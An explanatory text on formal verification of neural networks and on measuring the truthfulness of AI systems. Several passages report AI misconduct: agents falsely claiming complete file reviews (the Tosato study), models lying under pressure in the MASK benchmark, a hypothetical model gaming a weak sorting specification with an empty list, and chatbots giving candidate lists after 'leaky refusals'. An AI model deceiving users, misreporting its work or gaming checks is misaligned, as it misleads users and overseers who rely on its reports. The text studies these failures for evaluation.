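A trained neural network is a long arithmetic formula with fixed numbers in it, which makes it a suitable object for proof. Many networks are built from units that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take a network with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

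*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)

The output is *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>, and the specification requires it never to exceed 1.5. Testers could try a million pairs of inputs without finding a violation, but there would always be more pairs to try.

The simplest kind of proof, interval arithmetic, carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, so *h*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of *h*<sub>2</sub>, so the output is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the hidden units. The output could be 2 only if both units equaled 1 at once, which cannot happen because *h*<sub>1</sub> is positive only when *x*<sub>1</sub>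 is larger and *h*<sub>2</sub> only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is larger.

The remedy is to split the problem into two cases, depending on which input is larger. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub>, then *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> is not positive, so *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and the output is at most 1. If *x*<sub>2</sub> is larger, *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and the output is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

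Calculating ranges in this way is called bound propagation, and splitting whenever the bounds are too loose is called branch and bound. If the specification had been "at most 0.9", splitting could not have proved it, and a search would have found a counterexample such as *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, where the output is 1. A verifier ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

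Better bounds reduce the need to split. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1) ÷ 2, a straight line that touches it at both ends. Applying this to both hidden units gives

*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 1) ÷ 2 + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> + 1) ÷ 2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the proof needs no splitting. In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer, so most of the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting.

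Splitting can take a great deal of computation. Each ReLU either passes a number through or returns 0, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Practical tools depend on working out which state most ReLUs are in without splitting on them.

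### Collision avoidance in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby intruder to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. A set of 45 neural networks reproduced the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units and gave each possible piece of advice a score. The system chose the advice with the lowest score.

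Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a bad answer could still lie between the points they tried. Reluplex instead translates the network into equations and searches for an input that would violate the property. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities, by temporarily letting ReLU units take inconsistent values and then repairing them. It splits a unit into separate active and inactive cases only after five attempts at repair. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

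The table below gives the results for seven of the ten properties. The other three each concerned one network, and all of them held.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
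| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Not reported |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

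The last counterexample took 40,102 seconds to find. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table that engineers had already seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. Proof is particularly useful after retraining because a property that covers a whole range of inputs, unlike a set of old test cases, is no easier to satisfy once the network has been trained on known failures. Engineers can run the verifier on the new network to learn whether the fault is gone from the entire range.

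The 35 violations of the second property are less reassuring about specifications. The engineers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. That decision may well have been right, but it is also what De Millo and his co-authors described, a specification changed because of what the program does. Even if all ten properties held, they would not show that aircraft following the advice never collide. Katz and colleagues suggested establishing that by combining their method with work on how the aircraft move.

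### The competition in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each combining a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It uses straight-line bounds and splitting, mostly on graphics processors. A deliberately simple tool that searched for counterexamples and calculated bounds, but never split, solved 46%.

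The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. Three tools solved all 186 problems based on the 2017 properties, each within the 116-second limit. These included the property that Reluplex had failed to resolve and the one that had taken 11 hours.

Size is a poor guide to difficulty, as a selection of the winner's results shows.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
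| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | About 1 to 2 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest networks in the competition had only 100 parameters. The largest, VGG-16, had 138 million, but some of its 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models, were much harder to verify despite being about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. Their designers had already reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard operation to make verification easier.

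The 94% is not an estimate for networks in general. Participants propose the problems and vote on which to include in the main track. The sentence classifiers alone make up almost a third of the total, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. Some proposers also remove the easiest cases, which lowers the figure.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can make mistakes too, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, a new and unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, many of them because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one. The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one.

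These counts are probably too low. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so when two tools disagree, they require a counterexample from the one that reported a violation. If a tool wrongly claims a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, it keeps its points. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The proposers had removed the cases in which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have found a much better method for transformers, but a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have got the same score. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, which exposed false claims of proof by both NeuralSAT and the winner.

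A clean record in the competition gives limited assurance that a tool is correct. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems with no detected errors. If those problems were independent and every error was detected, this record would support, at 95% confidence, a rate of less than about one wrong answer in 1,000. An engineer who used such a tool to support a failure rate of one in a billion would still be relying on testing as evidence that the tool itself was correct.

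Proof checking is a better solution. The verifier outputs a proof that a smaller, independent program can check, rather than only the result "proved". Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, many results in neural network "verification" are unchecked output from complicated software, and some are not presented as proofs. The documentation for one tool describes the tool's positive results as "high-confidence but unsound" because they depend on sampling.

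Rounding by the computer can also invalidate a proof, because most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A different chip or software library may add a network's numbers in a different order and get a slightly different output. If a proof shows that an output stays only slightly below a limit, the output may therefore exceed that limit on the aircraft.

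Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues said that this did not guarantee sound results. The 2026 competition required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly, then ran it through one fixed version of standard software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Under earlier rules, the tolerances were so loose that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule makes the results reproducible but that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software. PyRAT, which came third, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

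This is a small, measurable version of Fetzer's gap between a logical structure and a machine. Engineers can narrow it by proving a property with some margin and testing the network on the hardware that will run it.

### What robustness leaves out

Much of the competition concerns local robustness, meaning that a network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. For an image, this usually means that each pixel's value can change slightly without changing the answer. The property is popular because the tester only has to supply a picture and its label, without defining what a pedestrian is.

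A network can be robust without being right. One that labels every sign "No Entry", for example, is perfectly robust. Developers trained some of the networks in the competition on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. One of these networks labelled only 57% of the unaltered test images correctly. The verifier showed that it was both right and robust on 35% of test images when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 2 steps, labelled 84% correctly and was provably robust on 66%.

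An accurate network may not be robust. Two of the three traffic sign classifiers labelled more than 95% of their German test signs correctly. Yet in the 45 problems, which allowed changes of 1 to 15 steps, the winning tool found 36 violations and no tool proved robustness in any. These results do not measure how often such changes would arise on a road, because a counterexample found by search may be a pattern that no camera would record.

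Proofs about individual images also leave most of the operating domain uncovered. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each may vary by 1 step out of 255 in either direction, covering every possible image would take about 10<sup>6,468</sup> such proofs. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but a new photograph of a real object will almost certainly also fall outside the regions already covered. Figures such as the 66% are therefore estimates from a sample of images, and distribution shift can make them wrong, as it can with ordinary test scores.

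Proof is much more powerful when a network has a few inputs with clear meanings. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks that predict how much life an aircraft component has left. Nobody can write down the right prediction for every set of sensor readings, but engineers can require the prediction to move in the expected direction as readings change, or to stay within a stated range under given conditions. These requirements can rule out certain absurd predictions but cannot establish that the predictions are accurate. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in the benchmark, proving the required property in 45 and finding violations in 17.

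The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to a safety property for chatbots. Some detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and others deal with medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. The proposers generated variations on a sentence, found the smallest box that contained all the resulting points, and required the classifier to give the same answer throughout the box. However, the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. The proof covers the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

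### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed a far more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that AI in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their safety.

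The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Unlike robustness, such a guarantee is the kind of property people want, and it could in principle connect directly to a safety target.

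The world model is the most vulnerable part. The engineers behind the first Ariane 5 in effect used Ariane 4's trajectory as their world model, and a flawless proof based on it would not have saved the rocket. A model for a self-driving car has to include how pedestrians behave, and one for a medical chatbot has to include what patients do after reading its answers. Fetzer doubted that logic could guarantee the behaviour of a chip, and patients are much less predictable. The informal step that worried De Millo and his co-authors occurs twice here, in describing the world and in stating what is acceptable.

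A world model does not have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. An engineer could assume that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the proof would then cover everyone who moves no faster. But a car that must be safe against every such movement might hardly be able to drive through a town. Dalrymple and his co-authors believe that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those without. Whether they can depends largely on how cautious the world models have to be. Monitors can also help by detecting when reality departs from the model.

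Small versions of the scheme already work. In one set of competition problems, a single network combines a controller, a description of the system it controls and a safety condition, and the task is to determine whether the condition holds in every possible state. These systems have two to six variables. The winner solved all 12 problems, and half of the conditions were violated. It also solved all 80 problems in another set, about the stability of a simulated drone. Those problems use a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's movement, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if the approximation is good, which someone would have to check by flying the drone.

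Proofs of this kind are a long way off for language models. These models have billions of parameters, while the transformers on which the winning verifier failed in more than a third of cases had 76,000. There is also no agreed specification of acceptable behaviour for language models, and faster verifiers would not provide one.

### When AI writes the proof

It may be easier to have a neural network write safe software than to prove the network itself safe. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark urges people to stop assuming that they must deploy powerful networks directly. A network could instead write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets a specification. A checker would verify the proof, and people would run the program rather than the network. They would not have to trust the network, because a sound checker would reject a false proof whether it came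 from deception or error.

Tegmark reported that AI succeeded on 27% of such tasks with Lean, 44% with Rust and 82% with Dafny, three languages with proof tools, and he expected rapid improvement. His group was also verifying Signal, which he said would be the first formally verified messaging app. The low figure for Lean is not a serious obstacle, because failures are visible and the AI can try again. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 96% of the time. In practice the AI would probably keep failing at the hard tasks, which would waste computing time but not produce an unsafe program.

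Vibecheck is more recent evidence of how little effort the work now takes. Two people at Stony Brook University, one of them an organiser of the competition, built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It beat every established verifier except the winner. But Vibecheck searches for proofs, and the evidence that it does so correctly is its test record. An AI-written program with a checked proof of its own correctness offers much stronger assurance.

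The specification matters more when proofs are easier to produce. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani's slides from August 2026, lists the weakness of formal verification as "high modeling cost", the work of describing a system and its requirements formally. It lists the weakness of AI agents as making things up. A proof checker catches steps the AI invents but cannot detect that the AI misunderstood a requirement.

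Suppose a program must sort a list of patients by urgency, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A human programmer would hardly ever exploit this gap, because the purpose of sorting is obvious, but an AI model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work may well find the empty list before it finds a correct sort. To close the gap, the specification also has to require that every patient in the input appear exactly once in the output.

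An AI model could write the specification too, but then the specification and the program would not be independent, as De Millo and his co-authors require. If the same model interprets the request, writes the program and proves it correct, one misunderstanding can affect all three (a common-cause failure), and the checker will still accept the proof. Having a different model write the specification helps only if the two models tend to misunderstand different things. It is better for people who know the work to read the specification and test it on examples, including programs it should reject. Colleagues would then discuss specifications as mathematicians discuss proofs, and specifications are usually shorter than proofs.

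How much AI helps with a proof depends on the task. A sorting routine or an encryption method has a specification of a few lines, so the proof used to be most of the work, and AI removes much of that work. For the French railway's payroll, the specification might be nearly as long as the program. Nobody has a complete specification for a pedestrian detector. The same goes for an assistant that must give true answers, because a proof would need a formal statement of the facts about everything the assistant might be asked.

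## Measuring whether a system's statements are true

Nobody can write down every fact that people might ask an assistant about, so evaluators estimate its truthfulness by asking it a sample of questions and comparing its answers with answers they trust. The result depends on which questions they choose, where the trusted answers come from, how reliably they grade the system's answers, and how they treat refusals to answer.

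### Building a test

An error rate applies only to questions like the ones in the test. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested whether citizens could trust chatbots on government services by using more than 22,000 synthetic questions, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?" A hospital would do better to sample questions that its own nurses have asked, because real questions are often vaguer than invented ones. Questions also become less useful once they are public, since developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis therefore uses both private and public questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publication does not seem to have helped the models.

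The Open Data Institute took its reference answers from gov.uk, the UK government's website, which is authoritative on most questions about how to claim a benefit. Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist, wrote a test about his own life, which he knows better than anyone, and a few of the 29 models he tried made no errors. Few evaluators have such reliable reference answers. Courts disagree about points of law, and medical guidelines change, so a correct answer key may be out of date within months.

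Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For free text, evaluators increasingly use another language model as the grader, which also makes mistakes. The best graders in Monperrus's test reached an F1 score of 0.93, a measure that combines the share of false statements a grader finds with the share of statements it flags that are actually false. Even a good grader can distort a low error rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, which exactly meets the 3% limit in the earlier example of Systems A and B. A grader that catches 93% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 2% of right ones will flag about 28 wrong answers and 19 right ones, for a measured error rate of 4.7%. Evaluators can correct for this by having people mark a sample.

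Refusals cause the most confusion, because the way they are counted can greatly change a model's score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions as a safety precaution, including some in *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model ranked second with 93% accuracy when the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older Claude model, and 94th with 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Neither figure gives an error rate, because a refusal is not a false statement. Evaluators should report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately so that readers can weigh them as they like.

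### From TruthfulQA to current tests

*TruthfulQA* (2021) was for years the standard test of truthfulness. Its 817 questions test for imitative falsehoods, which are false claims that models learn from human text, such as the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

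The test is much less useful than it was, because its questions and answers have been public for five years and developers have since trained models to avoid many common misconceptions. The paper warned that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field.

Newer tests mostly ask for facts that few people know. Google's FACTS suite separately tests answers from memory, answers found with web search, answers based on a supplied document, and descriptions of images. In the results that Hacks/Hackers reported in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 68.8% overall. An accuracy figure alone does not separate wrong answers from refusals, so this score does not support the article's conclusion that even the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2%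 with search, so the tools used can matter more than the choice of model.

AA-Omniscience allows this separation. Its questions cover business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, and models answer them from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so accuracy minus the net score gives the percentage of wrong answers. These are the results for three models released in 2026, to within about one percentage point.

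| Model, at its highest setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the current table. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. The comparison over time is imperfect because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, but that change lowered most scores. The newer Claude model made half as many errors as its predecessor without declining to answer more often, so nearly all the improvement came from answering more questions correctly.

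An error rate of 12% is still four times the 3% limit in the earlier example, and the rate is about 13% if only the questions the model answered are counted. These questions are deliberately difficult, so the figure does not measure how often the model errs on a nurse's routine questions. But when the model failed to give a fully right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, which shows how it tends to respond at the limits of its knowledge.

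Artificial Analysis calls that last proportion the hallucination rate, and some models score much lower on it. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, so no more than about 4% of all its answers can be wrong. But the lowest rate outside the Gemini family, 8%, belongs to a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model with a billion parameters came first on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 1%. Models that small contain very little knowledge and presumably keep their rates low by declining most questions. A buyer who compared hallucination rates without setting a coverage floor might choose one of them.

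### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation of why models assert falsehoods. They show that pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text, will lead to errors even if every statement in that text is true.

They compare writing a statement with judging one. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can sort them, by accepting a statement if the model's probability of producing it is above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

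error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The model can make two kinds of sorting mistake, and each leads to errors in what it writes. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1 ÷ |E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, it gives them too little probability, and most of the missing probability has to go to false statements. The term |V| ÷ |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this difference is small after pretraining.

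For example, if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no pattern to learn from and can sort true dates from false ones no better than chance. Its sorting error is one half, so the formula puts its writing error close to 100%, consistent with a random date being wrong 364 times in 365. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had derived a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but without allowing for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

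A finished product can decline to answer, so the argument does not make falsehoods inevitable. Some errors also have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, reliably gives the correct answer of 1.

### Marking that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from inventing things. Kalai and colleagues think models still do this because developers judge them by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked every answer right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only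 if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, which fits this explanation.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). At 0.9 it is 9.

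System A from the earlier example answered all 1,000 questions and got 100 wrong. System B answered 800 and got 20 wrong. The threshold determines which scores better.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 900 | 780 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 800 | 760 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 750 | 750 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 600 | 720 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 600 |

The two systems score the same at a penalty of 1.5, which is also the ratio of harm to benefit at which System B's refusals became worthwhile. In the table, each system is assumed to behave the same way at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the threshold so that a model can adjust its behavior to it. A single model could then be the best at every threshold.

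The scheme treats all errors alike, as its inventors acknowledge. They considered basing penalties on real harm but thought this impractical for general tests, because harm depends on the use and the user. It is more practical for a system with one stated purpose. A hospital, for example, can decide that a wrong dose does 50 times as much harm as a right dose does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.98.

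Their explanation of why falsehoods persist is also less well supported than their mathematics. They show that most tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in finished models comes from those tests. A laboratory could find out by training two copies of a model, one with marking that rewards guessing and one with marking that does not. Web search would not remove the incentive to guess, since ordinary marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Commercial pressure may matter as much as benchmarks. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that hedge less.

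AA-Omniscience in effect uses a mild version of the remedy. Its net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. System A still beats System B on that measure. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 67 would fall to about 43 at a threshold of 0.75 and to about −29 at 0.9, although a model that knew the threshold would probably decline to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues also doubted that separate hallucination tests would change much. They wanted the penalty added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers use to compare their models, such as *SWE-bench*, a test of software repair.

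### Calibration

A model can follow a confidence threshold only if its confidence matches how often it is right. Evaluators check this by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| 95% | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| 80% | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| 60% | 80 | 36 | 45% |

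The system is perfectly calibrated on its 800 most confident answers and overconfident on the others. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is a common summary of calibration and comes to 2.4 percentage points here. This average is small, but the errors fall at the confidence levels where the system has to decide whether to answer.

If an evaluator tells the system to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, it will answer the 120 questions in the third row. It gets 84 right and 36 wrong, and because each error loses 3 points, its net score is −24. It would have done better to decline them all, as System B does.

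A system can be well calibrated without indicating which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If a system is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence cannot help users decide which answers to check. Evaluators also need to measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Many systems state no probabilities, and a remark such as "I'm fairly sure" is hard to quantify. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking behaviour instead. An evaluator asks the same questions at several confidence thresholds and checks whether the system declines more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough to meet each threshold. This suits a design requirement because an overconfident system does harm by answering when it should have declined.

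### Accuracy without honesty

A system can give a wrong answer even when it can produce the right one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test to detect this, because many tests that claimed to measure honesty measured accuracy instead. They ask a model a neutral question and treat its answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and compare its response with that belief. They also compare the belief with the facts to score accuracy separately.

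A model might correctly say that a company recalled a product, then deny the recall when told to act as the company's press officer. It would get credit for accuracy but not for honesty.

The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples of six kinds, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). One kind concerns widely known facts. Another gives the model facts in private instructions and encourages it to mislead the user about them, so testers don't need to ask what the model believes. The other four test whether a model repeats a falsehood it has already told, invents statistics, continues a false draft, or writes disinformation on request.

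Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Most leading models scored well on truthfulness tests yet often lied under pressure. Directly altering a model's internal activity improved honesty somewhat, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (December 2025) develops one such method. The paper still described the best models as prone to lying under pressure, though models have changed a great deal since then.

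Some of the examples are debatable. A model that continues a user's false draft may, like a novelist, be writing for someone who knows the text is false, but that defence does not apply to a press statement addressed to the public. MASK treats a model's neutral answer as its belief, which avoids Evans and colleagues' doubts about identifying a model's beliefs. This is enough to detect contradictions, but it cannot show that the model believes anything in a human sense.

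The result matters to anyone who buys a system that someone else has configured. A drug company could supply an assistant that has hidden instructions to play down a side effect, and a test that asked the underlying model neutral questions would miss the bias. Evaluators therefore need to test the product with the same instructions it will have when people use it.

### Voting, law and medicine

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions. McQue reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9%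 contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, an error that could keep someone from voting.

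Anthropic objected that the testers had collected some of their data through an API, the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own products, so some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't check it. Companies had made the same objection to an earlier test, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. The objection is fair for Claude's own website, but people also ask questions through products built on the API, and they can be misled just as easily there.

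Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes a different test, with more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Two of the company's models searched the web often, Claude Opus 4.7 in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. Searching makes an up-to-date answer more likely, but these rates don't show how often the answers were right, which is what a voter needs to know.

NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, often once the user claimed to be in a hurry. The research team calls these "leaky refusals". An evaluator who asked each question only once would have recorded that all five refused.

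*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports experiments in which people who used a chatbot to learn about political issues gained about as much knowledge as people who searched the internet. Wrong answers therefore do not necessarily leave voters worse informed than they would otherwise be. But average knowledge can rise even when wrong answers cause a few people to miss a deadline, and a requirement for a voting assistant has to protect those few.

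Evidence from the courts comes mostly as a count of cases. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such invented material, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Nobody can turn that count into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI. The count could rise simply because more people use AI, and it leaves out invented material that judges failed to notice.

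Invented legal cases are easy to catch because anyone can look them up, but a real case that does not support the point it is cited for is harder to spot. Artificial Analysis now checks for both problems in its version of a legal work benchmark, which has 120 tasks. Graders compare each document with its sources and give no credit to one that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

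In medicine, an accurate system may still leave its users with wrong answers. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details and sometimes failed to pick the right one from several suggestions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a test that gives a model a complete description of the case will overstate how well it serves a patient who does not know what to mention.

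### Agents' reports on their own work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also make statements about what they have done. These statements are easier to check than most, because a log records every file the agent opened and every command it ran. Their accuracy matters because people increasingly read the agent's summary instead of the work itself.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, some containing planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs (about 55% of all runs), its final report was misleading, either because it claimed a complete review or because it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. Instructing agents to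 divide the work among helpers made reviews more complete, but most of the incomplete reviews still had misleading reports.

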